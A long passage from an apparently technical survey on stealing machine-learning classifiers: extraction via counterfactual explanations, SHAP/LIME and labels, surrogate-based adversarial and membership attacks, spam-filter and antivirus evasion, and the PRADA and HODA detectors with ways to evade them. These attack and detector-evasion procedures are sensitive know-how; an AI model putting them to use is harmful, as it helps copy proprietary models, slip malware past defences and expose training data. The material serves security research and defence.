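The label-only attacks on neural networks used almost all their queries to find points on the decision boundary and measure its orientation. Some services give this information to any customer who asks why they were refused. For example, a bank whose classifier refuses a loan may offer a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval.

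### What one refusal reveals

A hypothetical lender approves a loan if 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 45, where x₁ is income in units of $10,000 and x₂ is savings in units of $1,000. The attacker cannot see this rule. An applicant at (4, 2) has a sum of 20, so the lender refuses. By straight-line distance, the nearest approved case is (7, 6), an income of $70,000 and savings of $6,000.

The attacker now knows that (7, 6) lies on the boundary. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the change (3, 4) also gives the boundary's orientation. The boundary must be

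3(x₁ − 7) + 4(x₂ − 6) = 0, or 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 45

One answer has revealed the whole rule, whereas a line search using only labels would take about a dozen queries to find a single boundary point, because each label provides at most one bit of information.

Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough for a linear model with any number of features, provided the distance measure is smooth. Many lenders would prefer to minimise the sum of the absolute changes, because the applicant then has to change only one feature, but this measure is not smooth. In the example, the lender would tell the applicant to raise savings to 8.25 and leave income alone. This gives the attacker a point on the boundary but not the boundary's orientation. A second applicant at (5, 2) gets the answer (5, 7.5), and the two points determine the line. For p features, Otto and colleagues guarantee recovery with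 p + 1 counterfactuals. The attacker learns from the first which direction the lender moves applicants, then uses this to choose p more queries that give independent boundary points.

These results assume that the service finds the exact nearest accepted case and accepts any real numbers as inputs. The attacker also needs a refusal, since lenders rarely explain approvals. If a linear model refuses 30% of random applications, the attacker has an 83% chance of at least one refusal in five applications and a 97% chance in ten.

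Each answer reveals less about a curved boundary than about a flat one, but still a lot. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle, so each answer gives a point on the boundary and the boundary's orientation at that point. By comparison, the label-only attack on digit classifiers with 784 input features took about 133,000 queries to measure the orientation at one point.

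### Training on counterfactuals

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to use these answers for extraction. Their attacker sends ordinary records and trains a surrogate on those records and their counterfactuals, each with its label. The targets were small neural networks, and fidelity after 1,000 queries was about 94% for a model that predicts income from census data, 93% for one that predicts reoffending and 98% for one that predicts credit card default. These attacks used records from the same source as the target's training data. With uniformly random inputs, fidelity on the income model fell to about 85%.

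Aïvodji and colleagues compare this with a label-only attack that used 8,059 queries on the income model and reached 81% fidelity. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of counterfactuals. The label-only surrogate had an accuracy of 76.06%, and about 76% of the people in this data set earn $50,000 or less, so it may have predicted the same class for nearly everyone. A training set of records and their counterfactuals contains both classes in equal numbers, which prevents this failure even if the counterfactuals are far from the boundary.

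Treating counterfactuals as ordinary approved cases also puts the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place. Training tends to place a boundary midway between examples of opposite classes. With the refused applicant at (4, 2) and the counterfactual at (7, 6), the midpoint is (5.5, 4), where the lender's sum is 32.5. The surrogate would approve applicants with sums between 32.5 and 45, whom the lender refuses. More refused applicants close to the true boundary would reduce the error, but an attacker with a small query budget has few of them.

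Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, solve this by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and asking for its counterfactual. The two answers lie on opposite sides of the boundary at similar distances, so their midpoint is on or near the boundary. Suppose the lender leaves a small margin and returns (7.06, 6.08). The counterfactual of that point is (6.94, 5.92), and their midpoint is (7, 6). One such pair is enough to copy a linear model exactly. But the method works only if the service also explains how an approved applicant could be refused.

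### The clamping attack

Dissanayake and Dutta's Counterfactual Clamping Attack needs explanations for refusals only. It changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. For an ordinary approved case to which the surrogate gives an approval score p, the usual loss is −ln p. It keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the surrogate's boundary further and further away from the case. For a counterfactual, the attack uses

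loss = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)) if p ≤ 0.5, and 0 if p > 0.5

| Surrogate's score for a counterfactual | Usual loss | Clamped loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

Training on the refused applicants still moves the surrogate's boundary away from them and towards the counterfactuals. The clamped loss counteracts this only when the boundary is about to pass the counterfactuals, so the boundary tends to stop there. Forcing every counterfactual to score exactly 0.5 worked worse in the experiments, because real services often return points some way inside the approved region.

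Dissanayake and Dutta tested the attack on networks with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. The table gives the average fidelity after 400 queries when the attacker knows the architecture. "Ordinary" in the table means Aïvodji and colleagues' training method, with counterfactuals for refusals only.

| Data set | Ordinary, test data | Clamped, test data | Ordinary, random inputs | Clamped, random inputs |
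|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS reoffending | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

A surrogate with an extra hidden layer did almost as well, scoring 94% to 97% on test data. For credit card default, clamping also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 8.9 percentage points to 0.9.

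### How the error falls with more counterfactuals

Dissanayake and Dutta's main theorem applies to a simpler attack that involves no training. The attacker draws the tangent plane at each of n counterfactuals and takes the region that these planes enclose as a copy of the approved region. As n grows, the expected fidelity is

1 − ε, where ε is of order n^(−2/(d − 1))

and d is the number of features. The theorem requires that

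- the approved region is convex, so a straight line between two approved cases never leaves it
- the boundary is smooth, with a continuous second derivative
- the service returns the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance
- the attacker draws the queries independently at random, and fidelity is measured on uniformly random inputs.

The number of counterfactuals needed to reduce the error rises steeply with the number of features. Halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features, 32 times as many with 11 and about 1,000 times as many with 21. In simulations with spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than this.

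Few real classifiers have a convex approved region. If the refused region is convex instead, the tangent planes still work, but the attacker needs denser queries. For ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, Dissanayake and Dutta give a different guarantee. They divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each. If it passes through k cells, and at least a share v of all inputs have their counterfactual in any given one of them, then n random queries recover every piece with probability of at least

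1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

With 100 cells that each contain 1% of the inputs, about 760 queries give a 95% chance of success. A real attacker knows neither the number of cells (k) nor the share of inputs in each (v), and a cell that contains only one input in a million would take millions of queries to find. Attacks on deep networks have the same problem with neurons that rarely switch.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

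Neither guarantee covers decision trees, whose output jumps at each threshold. But each piece of a tree's boundary is a threshold on a single feature, so the features that differ between an input and its nearest counterfactual reveal thresholds exactly. Khouna and colleagues use this in their Tree Reconstruction Attack, which extracts functionally equivalent copies of single trees and random forests.

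Suppose a lender scores income and savings from 0 to 10. It approves anyone with savings above 7, refers the rest to a loan officer if their income is above 6, and refuses everyone else.

1. The attacker queries the centre of the whole square, (5, 5). The lender refuses, and the nearest different outcome is at income 6. The attacker cuts the square there.
2. In the left part, the attacker queries the centre again and asks for the nearest different outcome within that part. It is at savings 7, so the attacker cuts there too.
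3. The service finds no different outcome in either of the two resulting boxes. Each box therefore has a single label and needs no further queries.
4. The right part also needs a cut at savings 7 and two queries to confirm its boxes.

This takes seven queries. An attacker who already knew the tree and only wanted to prove it correct could start at (5, 6.5), where the nearest threshold is savings = 7. The upper part would then need one more query and the lower part three, for a total of five.

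Khouna and colleagues borrow this comparison with an all-knowing rival from the study of robots that explore unknown buildings, where it is called competitive analysis. In the worst case, a tree with sᵢ thresholds on feature i and n thresholds in total costs their attack

[2 · (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(sₘ + 1) − 1] / (2n + 1)

times as many queries as the all-knowing attacker needs. For the example, the ratio is 7/5. For five features with four thresholds each, it is 6,249 queries against 41. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that keeps dividing the space in this way can guarantee a better ratio, wherever in each box it places its queries.

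The measured counts are much lower than this worst case. The table shows averages for random forests trained on the COMPAS data, all copied with 100% fidelity.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The query count rises slowly because many trees in a large forest repeat each other, so a much smaller tree can represent the same function. The COMPAS data also make the task easy because they have only five features, three of which are binary. On single trees, the attack's advantage over path-finding was smaller for large trees trained on data with more than 40 features.

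The owner can practically compute the exact answers. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, find them within seconds, even for large ensembles. The condition that is harder to meet is that the service must search within any box the attacker names and confirm when it contains no counterfactual. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, note that deployed services rarely offer this. A lender that let applicants set limits on what they can change would come close to offering it.

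### Explanations that rank features

Many services explain a decision by listing the features that mattered most. Two common tools for this are SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the credit for the prediction, and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes an attack on both. The attack starts with a few samples per class, changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, queries the results and trains a surrogate on all the answers.

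Magara and colleagues tested which parts of this attack help, using 30 combinations of data set and target type, mostly with 1,000 queries. Replacing the ranking with a random choice of features made no difference on average. The ranking lowered fidelity by 0.16 percentage points with SHAP and by 0.64 with LIME, both well within the margin of error.

LIME also returns an interval for each numeric feature, such as "income between $30,000 and $45,000". Using the ends of these intervals to place new queries raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 in the best case. But by default these ends are quartiles of the data the owner gave to LIME, not thresholds of the target. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did equally well. The owner's intervals had a clear advantage, of about five points, only when the attacker lacked samples from most classes.

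Magara and colleagues then built an attack that does not use explanations and uses part of its query budget on bisection between samples with different labels. Its fidelity was 6.9 points higher than that of AUTOLYCUS with full LIME explanations on data with numeric features, and 2.5 points lower on purely categorical data.

A ranking therefore seems to help this kind of attacker little, whereas a counterfactual replaces a whole search. Gradients also reveal a lot about a model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of gradient queries needed to learn a two-layer ReLU network does not depend on the number of input features. Oksuz and colleagues report in their review that, in the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, a surrogate reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

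### What a vaguer answer would cost

A counterfactual is very useful to a refused applicant because it gives a concrete target, such as how much more to save, while a ranking of features shows only that savings mattered. Aïvodji and colleagues also point to European data protection law, which requires explanations for automated decisions that significantly affect people. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could even use an extracted copy of the classifier to estimate their chances before applying for credit, because a formal application can lower their credit score.

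Owners can choose among several kinds of counterfactual, but most protect the model poorly. The table shows the fidelity of the clamping attack on HELOC test data.

| What the applicant receives | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approved case | 95% | 96% |
| Approved case with few changed features | 95% | 96% |
| Approved case that leaves fixed features alone | 94% | 95% |
| Record of the most similar approved applicant | 95% | 96% |
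| Approved case with a safety margin | 92% | 95% |
| Artificial case that resembles real applicants | 80% | 82% |

Only the last kind reduced fidelity much. These cases often lie deep inside the approved region, so an applicant who follows one may have to save far more than the bank requires. The safety margin is easier to justify, because the applicant still gets the loan if circumstances change slightly. But Otto and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the size of the margin can make up for it with only one additional label query per counterfactual.

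Rounding also hurts the applicant more reliably than the attacker. Suppose the first lender's explanation changes only savings and rounds the target up to the next $1,000. Applicants with incomes of $40,000 and $50,000 now receive savings targets of $9,000 and $8,000 instead of $8,250 and $7,500. From these two targets, the attacker would conclude that $10,000 of income counts as much as $1,000 of savings, when the true figure is $750. Applicants with incomes of $0 and $100,000 receive targets of $12,000 and $4,000, which give an estimate of $800. The attacker can therefore reduce the error by choosing applicants with incomes further apart, but an honest applicant may have to save up to $1,000 more than necessary.

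Inexact counterfactuals prevent the exact extraction of trees, which requires every answer to be the nearest counterfactual, but they don't prevent approximate copying. In Khouna and colleagues' tests, surrogates trained on counterfactuals from a heuristic tool usually had higher fidelity than those trained on exact ones, probably because the heuristic counterfactuals were more varied. Offering each applicant several different counterfactuals gives them a choice of what to change, but it also raised the surrogate's fidelity in Aïvodji and colleagues' tests.

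Limiting the number of explanations per person seems a better compromise than blurring them. An applicant needs one or two, while the attacks on neural networks used at least 100. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and that a few hundred ordinary-looking requests are hard to detect. A lender that verifies identities before explaining a refusal would make it much harder to use many accounts. The limit would not protect a linear model with exact straight-line counterfactuals, because a single explanation gives an applicant enough information to copy it.

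## Surrogates built to attack the original classifier

Some attackers build a surrogate only to prepare a second attack on the target, whereas an applicant who copies a lender's classifier can use the copy as it is. The second attack may be an attempt to fool the target with slightly altered inputs, or it may be membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the target's training data.

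Both attacks also work without a surrogate, but each input then requires many queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, calculate that one direct method of fooling a digit classifier takes several thousand queries per picture. An attacker with a surrogate makes the queries once, to build it, and can then test any number of changes offline.

A surrogate built to fool the target can also be much less accurate than one built to replace it. Suppose the target outputs "yes" if x₁ + x₂ > 10, and the surrogate outputs "yes" if x₁ + x₂ > 12. Their outputs differ on every input with a sum between 10 and 12. But the quickest way to turn a "no" into a "yes" is the same for both, and any change that succeeds on the surrogate also succeeds on the target.

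### Papernot's loop

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used hard labels and a few real inputs to build surrogates for attacking the original classifier. One of their targets recognised handwritten digits.

1. The attacker collects seed inputs, for example ten pictures of each digit.
2. The attacker queries the target for their labels.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on all the labelled pictures.
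4. The attacker makes a new picture x′ from each existing picture x by moving every pixel a fixed step λ along the surrogate's gradient:

   x′ = x + λ · sign(gradient of the surrogate's score for the target's label)

5. The attacker queries the target for the new labels, adds these pictures to the training set and returns to step 3.

Suppose three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the surrogate's score for "7" rises with the first and third but falls with the second. With λ = 0.1, the pixels in the new picture have brightness 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient because labels alone don't reveal the target's gradient.

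This step moves the picture deeper into the surrogate's region for "7". A refined version reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, which also moves pictures towards the boundary. In one test with neural networks, this raised fidelity from 78% to 89%. Papernot and colleagues suggest it helps by keeping pixels from reaching the limits of the brightness range. Later loops step in the direction that increases the surrogate's error, so their new inputs are boundary queries.

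The training set doubles each round, so an attacker who starts with 100 seeds has made 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries after six rounds. The attacker can save queries by extending only a random sample of the pictures. If each round after the third adds 400 pictures, six rounds take 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

### The tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues tested the loop on digit classifiers they had trained through their own accounts at three online services. They altered 10,000 test digits to fool each surrogate, changing each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then sent the altered digits to the target. The first query count below follows from the doubling rule.

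| Service | Surrogate | Queries | Altered digits the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | network, 150 standard digits as seeds | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | network, 100 digits drawn by the researchers | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | network | 6,400 | 96.78% |
| Google | logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | logistic regression, refined loop | 2,000 | 97.72% |

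The two MetaMind surrogates classified 81% and 67% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target, so they would have made poor replacements. In a test on traffic signs, alterations made with a surrogate that was 60% accurate transferred at least as well as those made with surrogates that were 71% accurate.

These results are old, and the targets were easy. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which is especially easy to fool, and the Amazon and Google models already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. The alterations were also large, though Juuti and colleagues found that random noise of a similar size fooled a digit network only 7.5% of the time. Owners can also defend a classifier by training it on altered inputs. When Papernot and colleagues trained a local network on inputs altered by 0.3, only 1.3% of the surrogate's alterations of that size still fooled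 it.

### When transfer and fidelity need different queries

Juuti and colleagues increased the budget to about 100,000 queries and compared several query-generation loops on digits and German traffic signs. One of their new loops moves each picture towards a randomly chosen class, so the queries cover more of the boundaries between classes. Another randomly shifts each picture's colours without using a gradient. They also tested the line-search retraining of Tramèr and colleagues, which starts from random inputs.

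The table shows the traffic-sign results after about 110,000 queries. Targeted transfer means the target classifier assigns the altered picture to the class the attacker chose. The fidelity measure gives every class equal weight.

| Loop | Fidelity | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Line search | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Papernot | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Towards a random class | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colours | 62.5% | 27.5% |

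Random colours therefore work better for an attacker who wants to replace the target classifier, while steps towards random classes work better for one who wants to fool it.

Untargeted transfer, which succeeds if the target predicts any wrong class, can take far fewer queries. With five real photographs for each of the 43 signs, or 215 label queries, alterations made using the surrogate fooled the target 91% of the time. On digits, the same number of seeds per class gave only 20%, so such a small query budget isn't enough for every task.

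Confidence scores improved transfer more than they improved fidelity. With 50 real pictures per digit, they raised untargeted transfer from 48% to 65%, while fidelity rose by at most three percentage points on either data set.

The surrogate's architecture also affects fidelity and transfer differently. Using a surrogate more complex than the target usually did not reduce fidelity, but 19 of 20 pairs with mismatched architectures had lower transfer than matched pairs. Papernot and colleagues had called the effect of architecture limited, although transfer ranged from 43% to 76% in one of their comparisons.

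### Four loops against spiking networks

In October 2026, *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* compared four of these loops on ordinary and spiking networks. The spiking networks convert each pixel into random pulses. A pixel with brightness 0.7 sends a pulse with 70% probability at each of ten time steps, so the same picture can get different labels on different queries.

The table shows the results on MNIST digits with a budget of 102,400 label queries.

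| Loop | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, spiking | Targeted transfer, ordinary | Targeted transfer, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 96.1% | 90.3% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| Away from the current class | 87.0% | 90.9% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Towards a random class | 98.4% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 15.4% |
| Random brightness | 83.4% | 88.1% | 6.6% | 4.9% |

Surrogates trained with Papernot's loop gained most of their fidelity early. Against the ordinary network, fidelity was about 72% after the 100 seeds, 90% after 800 queries and 96% at the end. Against the spiking network, it peaked at just under 90% after 12,800 queries, then declined in two of three runs, probably because wrong labels accumulated.

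The randomness of the answers also limits fidelity. If a target returns "3" for an input 64% of the time, a surrogate can match its answer to that input at most 64% of the time. On random inputs, agreement with the spiking targets was 38% lower on average than with ordinary targets, but 8% lower after correcting for this limit.

For Papernot's loop on MNIST, sending each query five times and taking the majority answer raised targeted transfer from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the level for the ordinary network. Fidelity stayed at 90%. The spiking design therefore increases the number of queries the attack needs but does not stop it.

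On CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied, all four loops copied the ordinary network badly, with fidelity between 23% and 31%. Untargeted attacks still transferred 44% to 51% of the time, while targeted attacks transferred at most 7% of the time. The experiment had no comparison with random noise, so some of the untargeted transfer may have occurred because the target was easy to fool rather than because the surrogate was useful.

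### Moving membership queries into one extraction phase

Label-only membership inference uses the distance between a record and the decision boundary, which tends to differ between training records and others. Measuring this distance on the target takes about 10,000 queries per record in one established attack. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) instead query the target to build a surrogate, then measure all the distances on the surrogate.

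The attacker starts with a set of real records about a tenth the size of the target's training set and creates variants by randomly flipping features. From these variants, the attacker keeps the ones the surrogate is least certain about, selects a varied subset, and then picks those closest to records on which the surrogate and target differ most. The target labels these, and the attacker retrains the surrogate.

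The table shows how often the attacker correctly judged whether a record belonged to the training data. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Data | Queries | Fidelity | Correct using surrogate | Correct using target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.7% |
| Locations | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchases | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| Purchases | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
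| Texas hospitals | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| Texas hospitals | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

A million queries would be enough to test only 100 records directly, or 1% of the 10,000 training records in the purchase and hospital data. An attacker with fewer than 100 records to check should query the target directly, while one with thousands would save many queries by extracting the target first.

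This attack needs fewer queries than direct membership inference, but a million queries is still 100 per training record. Getting results close to the target's required a copy with fidelity of around 90% or more. A rough copy good enough to fool a target reveals much less about the target's training data. The targets were also deliberately overfitted, with nearly perfect accuracy on training records and only 54% to 66% on others. Models that generalise better usually leak less.

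### An email filter and four antivirus products

Security products are natural targets for these attacks because their opponents want to know what will get through. For example, the commercial email filter Proofpoint Email Protection put scores, not just a spam label, in message headers, the technical lines that accompany an email. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the filter on them and use the copy to write emails that would score better.

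The entry does not give the number of emails, the copy's fidelity, or which parts of the emails an attacker would change. The case therefore shows that exposed scores created a weakness, but not how large a query budget was needed to exploit it. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies the copied part as MLX, a spam engine that customers commonly use together with another scoring service, so a better MLX score may not be enough to get an email delivered. Proofpoint also described measures that customers could take.

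Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, attacked four of the ten leading antivirus products for home users and three public malware classifiers. They saw only whether each file was labeled malware or harmless, and did not know the products' training data or features. A small query budget matters because vendors update their products often, so a slow attack may copy an outdated version.

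With at most 4,000 queries per product, their best method combined active learning with knowledge from other malware data and reached 97% to 99% agreement. Much of this agreement could occur without copying, because two good detectors agree on most files. If each is right about 98% of files, they must agree on at least 96%.

Rigaki and Garcia then altered malware files until the surrogate accepted them, and tested the altered files on the products. With one of two alteration methods, most surrogates got more than 40% of the files past two of the products, but none did very well against the other two. High agreement between a surrogate and a product on ordinary files therefore did not guarantee that files altered to fool the surrogate would also fool the product. Testing alterations directly on the products worked better, but it was slow, and vendors could easily detect it when the product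 was online.

### PRADA: distances between queries

Owners of online services can look for the patterns these loops leave in a customer's queries. PRADA, a detector developed by Juuti and colleagues, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one with the same label. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve.

Synthetic queries disturb the bell curve of distances because the attacker controls the step size. In Papernot's loop, moving each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.1 produces a new picture at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, unless some pixels reach the brightness limit. Many distances therefore cluster around the same value. After 100 queries, PRADA starts calculating a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

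| Target and threshold | False alarms | Papernot | Random class | Random colours | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 120 queries | 130 | not tested | 5,560 |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

The false-alarm rate in the last row excludes honest customers whose queries are sequences of similar images, such as a car that photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches. These sequences also produce many similar distances. They caused many false alarms at the threshold of 0.94, so an owner with such customers would have to choose a lower threshold and miss the best attack.

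PRADA detects gradient-based extraction attacks soon after their first synthetic queries. By then the attacker has labels for the real seed images, and on traffic signs 215 of these were enough for untargeted adversarial examples to transfer 91% of the time. Detection is early enough to stop the attacker from building a good copy of the classifier, but may be too late to stop an attack that only needs to cause any misclassification.

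An attacker can also add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many additional queries as the original attack. Their attempts to generate suitable pictures failed, so the actual number may be higher.

Other synthetic queries may not need this disguise. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an attack that generates all its pictures, and reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 queries. *D-ADD* (2025) confirms that PRADA works against Papernot's loop, but in its own comparison finds only a subtle gap between the scores of honest and malicious customers.

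### HODA: how hard the queries are

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) measures how difficult queries are for the target. The owner saves several versions of the target during training and runs each query through all of them. A query's hardness is the point in training after which its label no longer changes. With five saved versions, a picture labelled "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog" is easy because its label settles early, while one labelled "cat, dog, cat, frog, dog" is hard because its label settles only in the last version.

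Most pictures like those in the training data are easy for a good classifier, while synthetic pictures and photographs of unfamiliar subjects are usually hard. HODA counts how many of a customer's queries fall into each level of hardness and compares this distribution with the one for normal pictures.

The table shows detection rates for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last column covers two attacks that send real photographs from other collections. HODA used 11 saved versions of the target.

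| Detector | Queries examined | False alarms | Papernot | Random class | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 96.7% | 94.2% | 1.6% to 4.4% |
| HODA | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PRADA's detection rates of zero at 100 queries probably understate its performance. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues picked each attacker's queries at random from 50,000, so a synthetic image and the image it was made from would seldom both appear, and the distances PRADA uses to detect attacks would be missing. Its failure to detect attacks that use real photographs is more serious, because those images weren't generated with a fixed step. These attacks also worked better, reaching 68% to 72% fidelity with 50,000 labels, compared with about 35% for the two loops.

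HODA detects these photographs because their subjects differ from those the target was trained on. In-distribution pictures give it much less evidence of an attack, because the target finds them as easy to classify as honest customers' pictures. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that when attackers made such pictures 90% of their queries, HODA no longer reliably detected the attacks that used other photographs on the CIFAR-10 classifier, even after 4,000 queries. Because only one query in ten is then part of the original attack, the attacker needs ten times the query budget.

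The false-alarm rates depend on how well the owner knows the customers. The simulated honest customers sent pictures from the target's own test set, but a real customer with unusual photographs could look like an attacker. Even a rate of 0.02% would flag 200 of a million honest customers, probably more than the number of real attackers. An alarm is therefore a better reason to examine an account, or to limit or alter its answers, than to block it immediately. Both detectors judge each account separately, so they are weaker against an attacker with many accounts, as is a limit on explanations.

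## Copying an image classifier with real pictures

PRADA and HODA are worst at detecting queries that use pictures like those honest customers send. Such pictures also make the best training data for a surrogate, so an attacker who has enough of them doesn't need to alter or invent any inputs.

Oliynyk and colleagues measured how well this simple attack works on three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. They attacked each target in 180 settings, varying the surrogate's architecture, the pictures, the query budget and the method of choosing queries. Two targets were ResNet-34s, a common 34-layer design with about 21 million parameters, and the third was SimpleNet, which has about 5 million.

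### Fidelity at five query budgets

The table shows the results of the attack on a ResNet-34 with 93.61% accuracy. The surrogate was also a ResNet-34, but it was pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the target started from random weights. The queries came from the target's training images. The last two columns are derived from the study's accuracy and fidelity figures.

| Queries | Fidelity | Target's correct answers copied | Target's mistakes copied |
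|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.7% | 81.9% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 87.2% | 91.1% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 94.6% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 96.9% | 26% |
| 45,000 | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21% |

The benefit of extra queries shrinks quickly. Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000 removes more than half of the disagreements between the two models, while the next 35,000 queries remove only about a third of the rest.

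At low budgets, a surrogate smaller than the target worked better than one with the same architecture. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 reached 82.5% fidelity, almost four points more than the ResNet-34. At 45,000 queries they were practically level. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore advise attackers to match the surrogate's size to the amount and variety of their data rather than to the target.

### Why mistakes are the hardest part to copy

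A surrogate agrees with the target when both are right or when both make the same mistake. The share of the target's mistakes that the surrogate copies is

(fidelity − share of pictures both models get right) / (1 − target's accuracy)

With 45,000 queries, this comes to (93.50 − 92.15) / (100 − 93.61), or 21%. The target misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test pictures. The surrogate repeated 135 of these mistakes, gave the true class for 452 pictures and chose a different wrong class for 52. The two models disagreed on 650 pictures, and 78% of these were among the 6% of test pictures that the target got wrong.

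With more queries, the surrogate copied more of the target's correct answers but a smaller share of its mistakes. A weak surrogate probably makes many of the same mistakes as the target simply because the same pictures are hard for both, and it starts to get these pictures right as it improves.

The target's labels for its own training pictures must also have contained few mistakes to learn from, because a network usually classifies those pictures almost perfectly. Pictures that the target has not seen should reveal more of its mistakes. The results for CINIC-10, another collection with the same ten classes, support this. A ResNet-18 surrogate trained on 45,000 CINIC-10 pictures reached 89.6% fidelity, between the results for 5,000 and 10,000 original pictures. But it copied 43% of the target's mistakes, compared with about 35% for the surrogates trained on original pictures. With SimpleNet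 as the target, the gap at similar fidelity was larger, at 43% compared with 29%.

Since correct answers are easier to copy, a more accurate target is usually easier to copy too. With 45,000 original pictures and matching architectures, fidelity rose from 90.6% to 93.5% to 96.8% as target accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.6% to 97.1%. This pattern holds only if the surrogate is capable enough. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a SimpleNet from scratch on 45,000 generated pictures, and it reached 68% fidelity with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch but only 51% with the more accurate ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet.

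Random differences in training also make a copy disagree with its target. In their clothing experiment, Jagielski and colleagues reached 93.4% fidelity using the target's own data. When they also used the same starting weights and order of examples, fidelity rose only to 93.7%. The remaining differences came from the graphics processors, whose calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Agreement was highest on typical examples of each class.

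The experiment shows that even labels for all of the target's training pictures don't guarantee an exact copy. However, the clothing models were right only about 90% of the time, and surrogates of more accurate targets have exceeded 93.7%.

### Letting the surrogate choose the pictures

An attacker with more pictures than queries has to choose which pictures to send. *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses active learning to choose them, in an attack now known as ActiveThief. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack works as follows.

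1. The attacker picks 6,000 random pictures from a large public collection and queries the target for their labels. Of these, 4,000 serve to check progress and 2,000 are the seeds for training.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the seeds.
3. The surrogate classifies all the unlabelled pictures in the collection, which uses no queries.
4. The attacker ranks these pictures by a selection rule and queries the target for the labels of the best 1,400.
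5. The attacker adds them to the training set, trains the surrogate again from the beginning and returns to step 3. After ten rounds, the budget is used up.

Pal and colleagues compare four selection rules:

- Uncertainty: pick the pictures for which the surrogate's scores have the highest entropy. Scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.36 bits, while scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have only 0.16, so the attacker would query the first picture.
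- Variety: treat each picture's scores as coordinates and repeatedly pick the picture farthest from all those already chosen. This rule is called k-center.
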